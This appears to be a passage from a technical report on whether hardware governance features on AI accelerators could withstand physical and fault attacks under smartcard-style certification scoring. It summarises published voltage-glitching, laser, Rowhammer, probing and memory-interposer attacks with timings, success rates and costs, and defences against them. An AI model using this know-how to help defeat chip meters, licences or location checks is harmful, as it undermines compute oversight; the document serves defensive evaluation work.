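Many faults occur because a signal arrives late. Each signal in a processor has to reach its destination before the next clock tick. Transistors switch more slowly when the voltage drops, so a short dip can make a slow signal miss the tick, and the circuit then stores a wrong value. Lee and colleagues note that disturbing the clock can have the same effect. The attacker needs a disturbance strong enough to cause a useful error, such as a skipped signature check, but not so strong that it crashes the chip.

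A voltage fault affects everything on the same supply rail, so the attacker only has to find the right timing and strength. An electromagnetic pulse comes from a small coil above the chip and typically disturbs a region around a millimetre across. A laser is much more precise, because its light frees charge in the silicon only within a few micrometres of the spot. Wang and Oswald classify voltage and electromagnetic faults as non-invasive and laser faults as semi-invasive, because using a laser requires partly opening the package. On an accelerator, the metal lid would block most of an electromagnetic pulse, so the attacker would probably have to remove it for that method too.

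In *Part II* of their study of hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) require governance hardware to withstand non-invasive attacks because an owner could repeat them on many chips.

### Eight million positions

A laser moved in steps of 10 micrometres has 40,000 positions to test on a smartcard chip of 4 square millimetres, and 8 million on a die of 800 square millimetres. The search time also depends on how quickly the chip restarts after each attempt. In an experiment on AMD server processors, researchers made about 1,100 attempts an hour. The table uses that rate in every row except the last, and assumes that each position is tested at 100 moments and 10 laser strengths.

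| Area searched | Positions | One attempt at each | 1,000 attempts at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcard chip, 4 mm² | 40,000 | 36 hours | 4 years |
| Accelerator die, 800 mm² | 8 million | 10 months | 830 years |
| Security block, 1 mm² | 10,000 | 9 hours | 1 year |
| Same block on an open sample, 1,000 attempts a second | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 3 hours |

Searching even the smartcard chip this way would take four years, so laboratories can't do it on the chips they already certify. They use the layout to choose an area and an open sample to test it quickly. A root of trust might occupy only a square millimetre of an accelerator, making it a smaller target than a whole smartcard chip. On an open sample, a test program can repeat an operation continuously, so the evaluator needs to restart the chip only after a crash. Moving the laser would add some time to the three hours in the table.

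An outside attacker doesn't have the layout but can still narrow the search. The root of trust runs at start-up, when the compute engines are idle, so its electromagnetic emissions could reveal roughly where it is.

The size of the die still matters for the parts of a governance feature that are outside the root of trust. Meters and cut-off circuits may be spread among the compute engines, and a laboratory that searched only the security block would miss them. But if each engine had its own meter, a fault in one meter would gain the owner little.

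### Voltage faults on large processors

A voltage attack on an accelerator has to overcome the capacitors that keep each supply rail steady. The current needed to pull a rail down is approximately

I = C × ΔV/Δt

where C is the capacitance, ΔV is the drop in voltage and Δt is the time it takes. With 10 microfarads, a drop of 0.3 volts in a microsecond takes 3 amperes, which a cheap transistor can carry. With 1,000 microfarads, it takes 300 amperes. The main supply of an accelerator needs large capacitors because its load is so heavy. But a root of trust uses little power, and if it has its own rail, an attacker may find it no harder to disturb than a small chip. An owner can also remove capacitors from the circuit board, though not those inside the package.

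Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, faced both problems on Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor used in Tesla and Mercedes-Benz cars. They worked out which of three main rails supplied the processor that starts the chip and removed capacitors from it. They targeted a check that normally blocks access to a factory test mode.

The start-up sequence contained 8.6 million possible moments for the fault, and a single pass through them would have taken eight and a half days. By studying the start-up code and signals on the board, the researchers cut this to about 221,000 moments, or eight minutes a pass. Leaked source code for earlier Tegra chips helped them considerably. The first two successes came after about eight hours, and after that they could repeat the fault in under ten seconds. They extracted the start-up code and the keys that decrypt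 later firmware, using equipment they describe as cheap and readily available. Nvidia reproduced the attack and told them that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reports a similar attack on AMD's Epyc server processors, which have several dies in one package and can draw more than 100 watts. Each processor's root of trust is a small security processor with its own start-up code. The researchers made the board's own voltage regulator briefly lower the supply voltage, and the security processor then accepted firmware signed with their key instead of AMD's. They controlled the attack with a hobbyist microcontroller board costing under 50 dollars.

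Once the researchers had tuned their settings, between 0.13 and 0.20 per cent of attempts succeeded on three generations of Epyc. At 1,100 attempts an hour, that is one or two successes an hour. The first success took less than six hours on each processor. The average wait afterwards ranged from 13.5 minutes on the oldest generation to 46.5 minutes on the newest, but successes came irregularly, so some waits could be much longer.

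The stolen secrets let the researchers compute the keys that sign each processor's reports about its own state. For the newest processor, they could compute the keys for every possible firmware version, so a firmware update from AMD could not have restored trust in that chip. The owner of an accelerator could use the same kind of theft to forge location reports.

Both attacks took place at start-up, so a large chip's heavy power use gives little protection against them. Some attacks don't require access to the board. According to Wang and Oswald, fault attacks on GPUs often misuse the software controls for voltage and clock speed, so a laboratory would have to test those controls as well.

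*From Glitches to Leaks*, a talk at the International Cryptographic Module Conference (ICMC) in April 2026, described faults in a commercial neural processor, a type of AI accelerator used in small connected devices. Over thousands of trials, the faults made the processor detect objects that weren't there or miss real ones, with high confidence, while the device kept running normally. The researchers used electromagnetic emissions to time the faults. The abstract doesn't name the chip or give a success rate or equipment cost. An owner who wants correct results from an accelerator would have no use for such errors in its calculations, but would benefit from a fault that made a meter undercount while the accelerator kept running normally.

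### Lasers and small transistors

To reach the transistors, a laser usually shines infrared light through the back of the die. The smallest spot a lens can produce is roughly

d = λ/(2NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. A wavelength of 1.06 micrometres and an aperture of 0.5 give a spot about one micrometre across. On a recent manufacturing process, a memory cell occupies about 0.02 square micrometres, so the spot covers around 40 cells.

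An attacker with such a beam can't reliably flip one chosen bit, but may not need to, because many different errors could make a chip skip a check. Smaller cells also hold less charge, so they are easier to flip. However, a pulse that hits many cells at once is more likely to crash the chip or produce an error that the chip detects.

Bittner and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Vasselle, Thiebeauld and others used a laser to bypass secure boot on a smartphone. The experiment shows that laser fault injection works on a complex processor, but current accelerators have smaller transistors, so it doesn't establish how well the method would work on them.

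A spot this small may also require a finer search. At a step of one micrometre, a security block of one square millimetre has a million positions instead of 10,000. With 1,000 attempts at each position and 1,000 attempts a second, the search would take about 12 days on an open sample. That is a large part of a three-month evaluation, but the equipment could run without supervision.

### Bit flips that need no laboratory

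Rowhammer is a fault attack that uses only software. HBM and the cheaper GDDR memory on workstation and gaming cards store each bit as a small electric charge. A program that accesses one row of memory cells many times in quick succession can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. Memory makers add circuits that refresh the rows at risk, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

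*GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight bit flips on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, after 30 hours of testing on each of four memory banks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate on the same model from 16 flips per gigabyte to about 114,000, and reached 377,000 on the A5000.

Nvidia had recommended error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence. ECC stores extra bits with the data, which let the GPU correct one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. With ECC switched on, Lin and colleagues still caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors on an A6000. They also caused one three-bit error that ECC changed to another wrong value without stopping the program. They used both kinds of error to gain administrator access to the host computer, although the detected errors worked only if the host lacked a common memory protection. Finding suitable bits took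 about four days and the final attack less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took about a minute.

Neither study flipped a bit in HBM. *GPUHammer* tested an A100 with HBM2e, and Lin and colleagues tested an A30 with HBM2. The newer attack also failed on several cards with GDDR memory, so the result may reflect differences in the memory's built-in protection. Rowhammer can still flip bits in HBM, as Olgun and colleagues found in 2023 with HBM2 chips on a test board without a GPU. HBM3 can correct some errors inside the memory, but Lin and colleagues expect several simultaneous flips could still get through.

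Putting memory inside the package doesn't stop Rowhammer either, because the attacking program runs on the GPU itself and needs no access to the memory's wiring. According to Lee and colleagues, some security designs treat HBM as trusted because an attacker can't easily tap its wiring.

An accelerator's owner would gain little from administrator access to the host, because they usually have it already. But Rowhammer would threaten a governance feature if the chip kept a meter reading, a licence or its firmware's working data in HBM. A designer could prevent that by keeping such data in memory on the processor die, which isn't vulnerable to Rowhammer.

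### What these attacks would score

The table gives rough scores on ENISA's scale, assuming that an expert needed more than a month to devise each attack, using public information and fewer than ten samples. The Rowhammer scores are for taking over the host computer, since nobody seems to have published a Rowhammer attack on a governance feature.

| Factor | Tegra X2 | AMD Epyc | Rowhammer, ECC off | Rowhammer, ECC on |
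|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | Over one month: 5 | Over one month: 5 | Over one month: 5 | Over one month: 5 |
| Identification: expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Identification: equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 1 | Standard: 1 | Standard: 1 |
| Exploitation: time | Under one day: 3 | Under one day: 3 | Under one hour: 0 | Under one week: 4 |
| Exploitation: expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 2 |
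| Exploitation: equipment | Standard: 2 | Standard: 2 | Standard: 2 | Standard: 2 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 13 | 19 |

All four totals are far below the 31 points required for AVA_VAN.5. The voltage attacks score the same as ENISA's example of a laser attack on a bare die. Without ECC, Rowhammer scores too low for any rating, because anyone with the finished program can run it. With ECC, the second attacker has to search each card for suitable bits, because their locations vary between cards.

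The Tegra total would rise to 24 if a laboratory rated the leaked source code as critical information, even though it was already online.

### Repeated checks, sensors and redundancy

The simplest defence in software is to check a signature or licence more than once. If each check needs a separate fault with success rate p, and the attacker makes 1,100 attempts an hour, the average wait to defeat m checks is

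1/(1,100 × pᵐ) hours

With p at 0.13 per cent, one check takes about 42 minutes to defeat, two take about three weeks, and three take nearly 50 years. These estimates assume that the faults are independent, but one long disturbance may defeat two checks that run close together. Random delays between the checks make this harder, because the attacker can't predict when the second one will run.

Bittner and colleagues list other software defences. A programmer can represent "valid" and "invalid" by numbers that differ in many bits, so that a few flipped bits don't turn one into the other. The program can also count the steps it completes to detect a skipped one. Most of these defences were in the leaked code for a later version of the Tegra X1 but not in the X2.

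Hardware sensors can detect abnormal voltage, light or temperature. Nvidia has patented a circuit in which one part of a chip monitors the power supply of another, so that a voltage dip doesn't disable the circuit meant to detect it. Sensors are especially effective if they limit the number of attempts. If a chip permanently disabled itself whenever it detected a fault, and it detected half of all attempts, an attacker who succeeded in 0.13 per cent of attempts would destroy nearly 400 chips for each success.

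A false alarm would then destroy an expensive accelerator. If each of 100,000 chips had one false alarm in ten years, their owners would lose 10,000 chips a year. Sudden changes in workload cause voltage dips on an accelerator's main supply, so a sensor there has to tolerate larger dips than a smartcard's sensor does. Petrie and Aarne list a low false-alarm rate among their design requirements. A separate power supply for the root of trust would allow stricter limits, and a chip could restart after the first few alarms.

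With redundancy, two circuits perform the same calculation and compare the results. A large die lets its designer put the two copies several millimetres apart, where one laser spot can't reach both. A voltage dip may still affect both copies in the same way if they share a supply and run in step, so one should run slightly later than the other.

Evaluators can test these defences by finding settings that cause useful errors on an open sample, then measuring how many of those errors get through with the defences switched on. They have to repeat this with each type of fault, because a voltage sensor may miss an electromagnetic pulse. Simulations can help check the software, but Bittner and colleagues point out that no existing model covers every fault.

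Evaluators also have to measure how quickly the chip responds. In the Rowhammer experiments, the GPU kept running programs for up to 10 milliseconds after it detected double errors, and Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond to take over the host. A root of trust should therefore stop before it uses the wrong value.

If n independent attempts all fail, evaluators can conclude only that the attacker's true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Two weeks at 1,100 attempts an hour gives 370,000 attempts, but an attack with a success rate just below that limit would still succeed about once every five days. Testing ten accelerators in parallel for the same two weeks would raise the average time between successes to about seven weeks.

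## Do stacked memory and advanced packaging keep invasive attackers out?

An attacker has to expose the silicon before aiming a laser at a chip or touching its wiring with a needle. This takes little work on a smartcard. An accelerator's package is far more complicated, and makers treat it as a security barrier. Such a barrier adds few points under the smartcard method's scoring rules.

### What a package adds to the score

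A package earns points only if the maker includes it in the target of evaluation (TOE). ENISA leaves this choice to the maker. Including the package also affects the security requirements for the development and production sites. For an accelerator, auditors might have to visit the companies that make the interposer and the HBM stacks.

The laboratory rates the effort needed to prepare a package as low, medium or high. Most smartcards and standard plastic packages rate low, because ordinary mechanical or chemical methods can remove the packaging. Preparing a medium-rated package carries a relatively high risk of destroying the chip. Examples are a package glued on top of another and a chip with several hundred connections that an attacker has to map and rewire. High-rated work requires several experts and rare, custom-made tools, for instance to separate two joined chips that depend on each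 other.

ENISA shows the effect of packaging with three versions of the same laser attack on the same vulnerable chip. The attack scored 18 when the chip was a bare die. In the other two versions, the chip was in packages that are harder to get through.

| Package | Preparation effort | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare die | Low | 8 + 0 | 10 + 0 | 18 | Basic |
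| Package-on-package | Medium | 8 + 1 | 10 + 2 | 21 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Chip-on-chip | High | 8 + 2 | 10 + 4 | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |

In the package-on-package example, the chip lies between two small circuit boards, with resin filling the gaps. The chip works without the device above it, so the attacker can discard that device. In the chip-on-chip example, the vulnerable chip works only when connected to the other chip. The attacker has to separate the two without damage, then reconnect them through a purpose-built board with very fine contacts. This attack still scores seven points below what AVA_VAN.5 requires.

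Six points is a low score for this much work. If the laboratory rated several experts and bespoke equipment in the ordinary columns, the chip-on-chip attack would score 15 for identification and 16 for exploitation, a total of 31, and the chip would pass. But ENISA says that the package points cover all the factors involved in preparation, so the laboratory can't score the experts, tools or ruined samples separately. In the example, the attacker would destroy "many" chips while working out the best approach, yet the attack is rated at fewer than ten samples.

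The result also fits poorly with ENISA's rule that an attack using bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate. High preparation effort requires bespoke tools by definition, but the example scores one point below Moderate. ENISA acknowledges that methods for preparing packages, and for rating their difficulty, are less mature than those for side-channel attacks and fault injection. It expects to revise the rules if necessary and tells evaluators to consult outside specialists, such as universities, when they are unsure. Smartcard laboratories would probably need that help with an accelerator.

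A package can still determine whether a chip is certified. If the easiest attack through the package scores 25 points before the package is counted, a high rating for the package raises the total to 31. But the package adds no points to an attack that doesn't go through it. The voltage attacks on the Tegra and Epyc processors would stay at about 18 points in any package, because the attackers worked on the circuit board.

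### Reaching the processor from behind

Makers mount accelerator dies face down (flip chip), so the transistors and wiring face the interposer and the back of the silicon faces the cold plate. Because the HBM sits beside the processor, an attacker who removes the cold plate and any lid can reach the back of the processor without touching the memory.

ENISA rates standard flip-chip packages as low when the attacker works from the more accessible side, typically the back. By that rule, a laser attack through the back of an accelerator's processor would earn no package points. A laboratory might argue for medium if it kept breaking packages, since a large assembly of silicon, resin and metal can warp or crack when someone removes its lid. That argument is weaker for some accelerators, which have only a frame around the silicon instead of a lid.

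The rating depends on which part of the package the attacker wants to reach. The next table applies ENISA's categories to an accelerator, assuming the maker has claimed the package.

| What the attacker wants to reach | What is in the way | Likely rating | Extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the processor die | Cold plate and lid or frame | Low | 0 |
| Upper wiring layers of the processor | Interposer joined to the front of the die | High | Up to 6 |
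| Wires between processor and HBM | Dies above, substrate below | High | Up to 6 |
| Processor die with memory on top | Memory dies that the processor may need | High, or not practical | Up to 6, or the highest band |
| Supply rails on the circuit board | Nothing inside the package | None | 0 |

The exploitation points can also drop to zero. Suppose an attacker opens one accelerator to learn how its root of trust works, then finds a software flaw that works on unopened ones. Repeating the attack doesn't require opening another chip, so even the strongest package adds only the two identification points. This is one of the more worrying uses of an invasive attack against a governance feature, because the attacker can sacrifice a few chips and keep the rest intact.

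### Tapping the wires to the memory

The wires between the processor and its HBM are much harder to reach than the back of the die because they run through the interposer, under the dies they connect. Each HBM stack in Blackwell Ultra has 1,024 data wires, each carrying roughly 8 gigabits a second. Lifting a stack off breaks all its connections, and a replacement path through an external board would have to preserve signals designed to travel only a few millimetres.

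An attacker looking for a single value might not need every wire, because HBM divides its connections into channels. They could concentrate on the few dozen data wires in one channel and the wires that carry its commands. ENISA also tells laboratories to look for ways around a chip's dependence on its partner, such as running external memory at a lower frequency. This helps the attacker because slower signals tolerate longer wires. A chip could block this by refusing to start when its memory clock is below the normal range, but evaluators would then have to test whether an attacker could bypass that check.

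Some targets may not depend on HBM. If the root of trust can start and sign messages without HBM, a broken memory connection won't stop an attack on its key. The case then resembles package-on-package, where the chip works alone, and the package can add at most three points. Evaluators could check this early by starting a sample with its HBM disabled.

They should also look at the test connections that memory makers build into HBM so that customers can check the stacks after assembly. If any of these led outside the package and still worked in the finished product, an attacker could reach the memory without opening the package.

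No one seems to have published a successful tap on the HBM wiring of a working accelerator. This is only weak evidence of resistance, given the lack of published attempts. But the physical obstacles are real, and a laboratory could reasonably score an HBM tap much higher than an attack through the back of the processor.

### Putting the memory on top

Stacking memory directly on the processor would reverse part of this assessment. The memory dies would cover the back of the processor, and their metal wiring would block a laser. An attacker would have to remove them without destroying the processor, then replace them if the processor needed memory to start. ENISA's chip-on-chip example is the closest match to this design.

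Newer bonding methods join dies with contacts a few micrometres apart, much closer together than those between a die and an interposer. Reconnecting dies after separating them might be impossible with current methods. A laboratory could rate such an attack "not practical", which would put it in the highest band. The scale has nothing between six points and this rating, so a small disagreement about whether anyone could separate the dies might decide the outcome of certification.

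Some accelerators already stack processor dies. AMD's MI300X, for example, has compute dies on top of larger dies that handle memory and communication. Protection in such a design depends on which die contains the root of trust, because the back of an upper die faces the cold plate, while a lower die has other silicon above it.

Designers have been reluctant to put HBM on top of large processors because the processor's heat would have to pass through the memory. A maker is unlikely to accept this thermal problem just to gain six points.

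### Keeping an opened chip alive

A rough calculation shows how quickly an opened accelerator would overheat without its cold plate. If P is the heat produced in watts and C is the energy needed to warm the silicon by one degree, the temperature initially rises at

P/C degrees a second

Two dies with a combined area of 1,600 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.75 millimetres have a heat capacity of about 2 joules per degree. At 1,000 watts, they would heat by 500 degrees a second and pass 100 °C in about 0.15 seconds. At 20 watts, with the compute engines off and the root of trust working, they would take around seven seconds to reach that temperature. Heat escaping into the board would lengthen both times.

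Seven seconds is enough to observe many start-up operations, and even modest cooling would extend that time. Whether an accelerator can start at 20 watts depends on its design, and makers don't usually publish how much power start-up needs.

Chip makers have also had to study their own processors under load. Around 2000, Intel engineers described a transparent heat spreader that let them observe the back of a powerful processor while cooling it. Later equipment can spray coolant on the die. These tools are expensive and built for failure-analysis laboratories, so an attack that needed them might count as using bespoke equipment.

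Some attack methods work better on a thinned die, but thinning makes the die harder to cool. A thin die spreads heat poorly, so it develops hot spots, and it breaks easily when someone presses a cold plate against it.

Cooling matters most when the attacker wants to keep using the accelerator. For example, an owner might cut the wire that lets the root of trust stop the compute engines. The altered chip then has to survive years of training at full power, with a hole in its silicon and a cold plate back in place. Cooling matters less to an owner who only wants to read a secret, because the chip doesn't have to work afterwards.

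### Reading and changing the circuit

An attacker with access to the die can use several instruments from semiconductor failure analysis. ENISA gives typical equipment classes for most of them.

| Method | What the attacker can do | Equipment class |
|---|---|---|
| Microprobing | Read or change the voltage on a wire with a fine needle | Specialised |
| Circuit editing | Cut or connect wires with a focused ion beam | Specialised for low-end models, bespoke for high-end |
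| Emission microscopy | See which transistors are switching from the faint light they give off | Specialised for low-end models, bespoke for high-end |
| Laser probing | Read voltages from small changes in reflected infrared light | Probably bespoke |

Attacking an accelerator would usually require the better models because its features are so small. Blackwell is made on a 4-nanometre-class process, though that name refers to a generation of processes and not the width of any wire.

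Microprobing suits old smartcards better than new processors. A needle is much wider than the finest wires, so the attacker first has to use an ion beam to build a larger contact. Circuit editing can reach finer features, and chip makers use it to test corrections to their own recent designs before manufacturing them, so it can work on advanced processes. But an outsider doesn't have the maker's full layout, and may find it harder to locate one wire among billions of transistors than to cut it.

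Laser probing does not require touching the wiring, because the voltage on a transistor slightly changes how much infrared light it reflects. In 2017, Tajik and colleagues used it to recover decrypted data from a 28-nanometre Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuits customers can configure. They could reach the back of the die because the chip was in a flip-chip package. In 2018, Lohrke and colleagues extracted a key from a 20-nanometre Xilinx chip with a related method, in which a laser heats the circuit and changes its current. Twenty nanometres seems to be among the smallest process sizes at which anyone has published a key extraction through the back of the die.

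Current accelerators are several generations ahead, but the lasers have not reached a hard limit. As with fault lasers, the smallest spot is λ/(2NA). A lens in contact with the silicon can reach a numerical aperture of about 3, so a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres gives a spot of roughly 0.22 micrometres. On a recent process, that would cover about two memory cells instead of 40. The attacker would see a mixed signal from neighbouring cells, which statistical methods might separate. Larger storage circuits would be easier to distinguish. An evaluation would have to test the actual chip, because success at 20 nanometres is little evidence of whether the attack would work on the 4-nanometre class.

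The fuses are an attractive target because they keep their contents without power. Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into the fuses of each Hopper-generation H100 accelerator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing Nvidia's patents, that only one security processor on the chip can read this key through the normal circuits. An attacker who images the fuses bypasses those circuits. In January 2025, the security company IOActive reported that it had used a focused ion beam to extract data from the one-time-programmable memory of Raspberry Pi's RP2350, an inexpensive microcontroller built on a 40-nanometre process. Fuse structures differ between chips, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the H100.

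A designer can avoid storing the key in the fuses in readable form. For example, the fuses could hold an encrypted key, and the chip could derive the decryption key from tiny random differences between its transistors, which it measures each time it starts. An attacker then couldn't recover the secret from the fuses of a dead chip and would have to observe a working one.

Destroying an accelerator to extract its key also gains the owner little if each chip has its own key, because the owner is left with one identity and no accelerator to use with it. Destructive extraction is much more useful if all chips share a secret, such as a firmware decryption key, or if an issuer would accept the dead chip's identity from another chip.

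Suppose an expert with bespoke equipment and only public information needs more than a month to devise an attack through the back of an accelerator, and another expert needs up to a week to repeat it on each chip. The attack scores 15 for identification and 14 for exploitation, a total of 29. The package adds no points if the laboratory rates the back as easy to reach. The chip would fail AVA_VAN.5 by two points. If repeating the attack took more than a month, the score would be 33 and the chip would pass. The outcome therefore depends more on how easily an attacker can find and read the right circuit than on the package lid.

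### Power wiring on the back

Conventional chips have their power and signal wiring on the front of the die, above the transistors, which leaves the back open to infrared light. Newer manufacturing processes move the power wiring to the back, where it may block that light. Intel has introduced this in its 18A process, and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's accelerators, plans it for A16. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin use earlier processes without it.

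Metal wiring on the back of the chip would block much of a laser's light from reaching the transistors. A focused ion beam can remove the metal, but cutting the power wiring may disable the circuit the attacker wants to observe. The attacker could work through small gaps in the wiring, restore part of the power supply, or look for other places where a signal reaches the surface.

Chip makers still need to find faults in such processes, which will create demand for new instruments. In 2023, Intel described new debugging methods it had developed for a test chip with rear power wiring. Some depend on test structures that designers add to the chip. An evaluator should check whether those structures also give an attacker a clear view of the root of trust.

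ENISA's package categories don't mention power wiring on the back of a chip. Because this wiring is part of the die and not the package, a laboratory would probably count the extra effort in the ordinary columns for time, expertise and equipment. A chip could therefore gain more points from this wiring than from its whole package.

### Why separate memory modules were easier

Attacking memory outside the processor's package can be inexpensive. In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, that used small boards inserted between a processor and a standard memory module. Researchers also call these boards interposers, but they are different from the interposer inside an accelerator. Keysight (2025), a maker of test instruments, puts the cost of the boards at $50 to $1,000.

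WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively recorded encrypted traffic between an Intel server processor and its DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with the traffic instead. Both attacks broke the confidentiality of protected programs and defeated attestation, the signed reports meant to prove that a machine is in a trustworthy state. Keysight notes that neither attack required a software bug or an exotic laboratory. A third attack, TEE.fail, extended the approach to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

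These processors encrypted their memory, but the same data always produced the same ciphertext at the same address. In simplified form, the processor stores

c = E(K, a, m)

where m is the data, a is its address, K is a secret key and c is the result. An observer who sees the same c twice knows that the same m was there both times. By watching a program whose behaviour they know, an attacker can learn which ciphertexts match which values and eventually recover a secret. An attacker who can also change the traffic may put an old c back at the same address, and the processor will decrypt it without noticing that it is out of date.

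Under the same assumptions as the voltage attacks, these attacks would also score about 18. An accelerator's HBM wiring has no socket where someone could insert such a board.

An accelerator may still depend on a vulnerable host. TEE.fail found that an attacker who stole keys from the host processor could also undermine the confidential computing of an attached Nvidia GPU without opening the GPU's package. A governance feature would inherit this weakness if it relied on the host processor to check a licence or keep a counter, but not if it ran entirely inside the accelerator's package.

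### Should accelerators encrypt HBM?

The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM, even in confidential-computing mode, so its compute engines work on unencrypted data there. NVIDIA says the memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools". In the same account, NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats the H100 helps protect against, but the protection it describes is mainly encryption of data travelling between the CPU and GPU.

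Gu and colleagues explain that the H100's threat model excludes opening the package and probing the wires to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because the designers consider this highly impractical. The H100 uses access controls to block the host from a protected region, which can include about 90 per cent of the memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues add that an attacker would have a high chance of permanently damaging the chip because of its dense connections and protective layers.

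That reasoning suits a cloud provider that wants a customer's data from one particular machine and would lose the data by breaking the chip. It is less convincing for an owner with spare chips. The word "everyday" also leaves out the failure-analysis equipment on which smartcard laboratories base their highest ratings.

Nvidia takes a different approach when the memory is outside the package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has separate memory chips on the circuit board, and the GPU encrypts traffic to and from them in confidential-computing mode, according to Nvidia's release notes. The difference suggests that Nvidia considers memory encryption possible on a GPU and trusts the HBM package as a barrier.

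It is less clear whether newer accelerators encrypt their HBM. In performance tests on Blackwell, work within GPU memory ran about as fast with confidential computing on as with it off. This is consistent with unencrypted HBM, but fast enough encryption hardware could give the same result. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection of "GPU execution, memory, and register states" on Vera Rubin, which could mean either encryption or access control.

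Encrypting Blackwell Ultra's HBM at full speed would take around 330 AES circuits. The memory can deliver about 8 terabytes a second, and a circuit that encrypts one 16-byte block per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz handles 24 gigabytes a second. The circuits might occupy only a small part of such a large chip, but they would use power and delay memory accesses.

Encryption alone wouldn't stop an attacker from restoring old data. The chip would also need to detect changes and track the current version of each block. Storing an eight-byte check value with every 64 bytes of data would use 32 of Blackwell Ultra's 288 gigabytes of memory, not counting version numbers. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, surveyed 51 designs for trusted execution environments on accelerators and found that many lacked memory encryption and couldn't defend against physical threats. The designs that did encrypt memory often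 had significant overhead, partly because designers had reused methods meant for other processors.

A governance feature has much less data to protect than a whole AI model. Its keys, licence and meter readings could fit in a small memory on the processor die, which would also protect them from Rowhammer. If some of that data had to be in HBM, the root of trust could encrypt only those records and keep their current version number on the die. An attacker who tapped the HBM wiring could then read the model's weights but couldn't reset the meter to an earlier reading.

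The laboratory would still have to test whether the attacker could change data in HBM that the meter relies on, such as the list of jobs waiting to run. If changing that data could make the accelerator run a job without counting it, protecting the counter would not be enough.

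## Do the scores mean the same when the attacker owns thousands of accelerators?

The scores in the preceding sections cover devising an attack and repeating it on one more chip. An owner trying to escape a licence or a location check may have thousands of accelerators to break, and can ruin a few while practising. ENISA's method partly covers this case, since it assumes attackers obtain their own samples and can study and alter them for as long as they like. Its other assumptions suit smartcards better than accelerators, because cards are cheap and each usually belongs to a different person.

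### What nine samples cost

An attack that uses fewer than ten samples scores no points for access to the target of evaluation (TOE), but with accelerators, those samples may be the attacker's most expensive purchase. In April 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 (Blackwell Ultra) accelerators cost about $550,000 in the United States, according to industry sources cited in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That is nearly $69,000, or roughly 60,000 euros, per accelerator, so nine would cost about 540,000 euros.

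An instrument at that price would count as bespoke equipment, a class that starts at 200,000 euros and adds five points in identification and six in exploitation. The accelerators add no points in either phase.

The comparison isn't exact, because the price of a server also covers its processors, memory and networking. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the cost of the earlier B200's chip module alone, and notes that most Blackwell revenue comes from larger systems. But an attacker may have to buy the whole server, and even if accelerators made up only 40 per cent of a server's price, nine of them would cost more than 200,000 euros.

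ENISA tells laboratories to take the cost of samples into account, but the points in the scoring table depend only on how many samples the attacker needs. This hardly matters for smartcards. If a card costs two euros, a hundred cost 200 euros, and the points mostly reflect the difficulty of collecting them. A hundred accelerators would cost six million euros. An attack that used slightly more than a hundred accelerators would earn three points for samples in the identification phase, two fewer than it would earn for using a single bespoke instrument.

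Prices also depend on the buyer. Export controls bar the B300 from sale in China, where a server cost about $1 million on the unofficial market in April. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by late November sellers there were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported similar advertisements. At the highest asking price, nine accelerators would cost $3.8 million, though buyers may have paid less.

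Renting a server was cheaper than buying one. The Standard's sources put the highest rents in China at 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month on a one-year contract. An attacker who didn't need to damage the chips could work on a rented server if the contract gave them physical possession of it, not just remote access.

For an owner with 10,000 accelerators, nine are less than 0.1 per cent of the fleet, and the owner can use them again after an attack that leaves them intact. The table's score of zero fits this owner fairly well, but it badly understates the obstacle for a small group that has to buy its first server.

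### When the number of samples makes an attack "not practical"

If an attack needs enough samples, ENISA rates it "not practical", which puts the chip in the highest band. The limits depend on n, the number of products the maker expects to build:

Identification: the smaller of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log n)²)

Exploitation: the smaller of 500 and n/(1 + (log n)³)

The logarithm is to base 10, and the evaluator rounds the result down. ENISA gives the example of 20,000 products, and the other rows in the table follow from the same formulas.

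| Products built | Identification limit | Exploitation limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 1,025 | 248 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

For a million chips, the formulas alone would give 27,027 and 4,608, so both caps apply. They apply to any model with a production run above about 55,000.

The exploitation limit makes sense when each accelerator has its own key, because nobody would use up 500 chips, worth 30 million euros, to unlock one more.

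The identification limit is harder to defend, because the owner pays for identification only once. Suppose an owner with 100,000 accelerators ruins 2,500 while devising an attack that works cheaply on the other 97,500. The ruined chips cost 150 million euros, or about 1,500 euros for each one unlocked. A government or a very large company might consider that a bargain, but the attack would count as "not practical" and the chip could be certified at AVA_VAN.5. This is an extreme case, since most published attacks use only a handful of chips. It arises because n is the total number of products built, regardless of how many one attacker owns.

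### From one more chip to ten thousand

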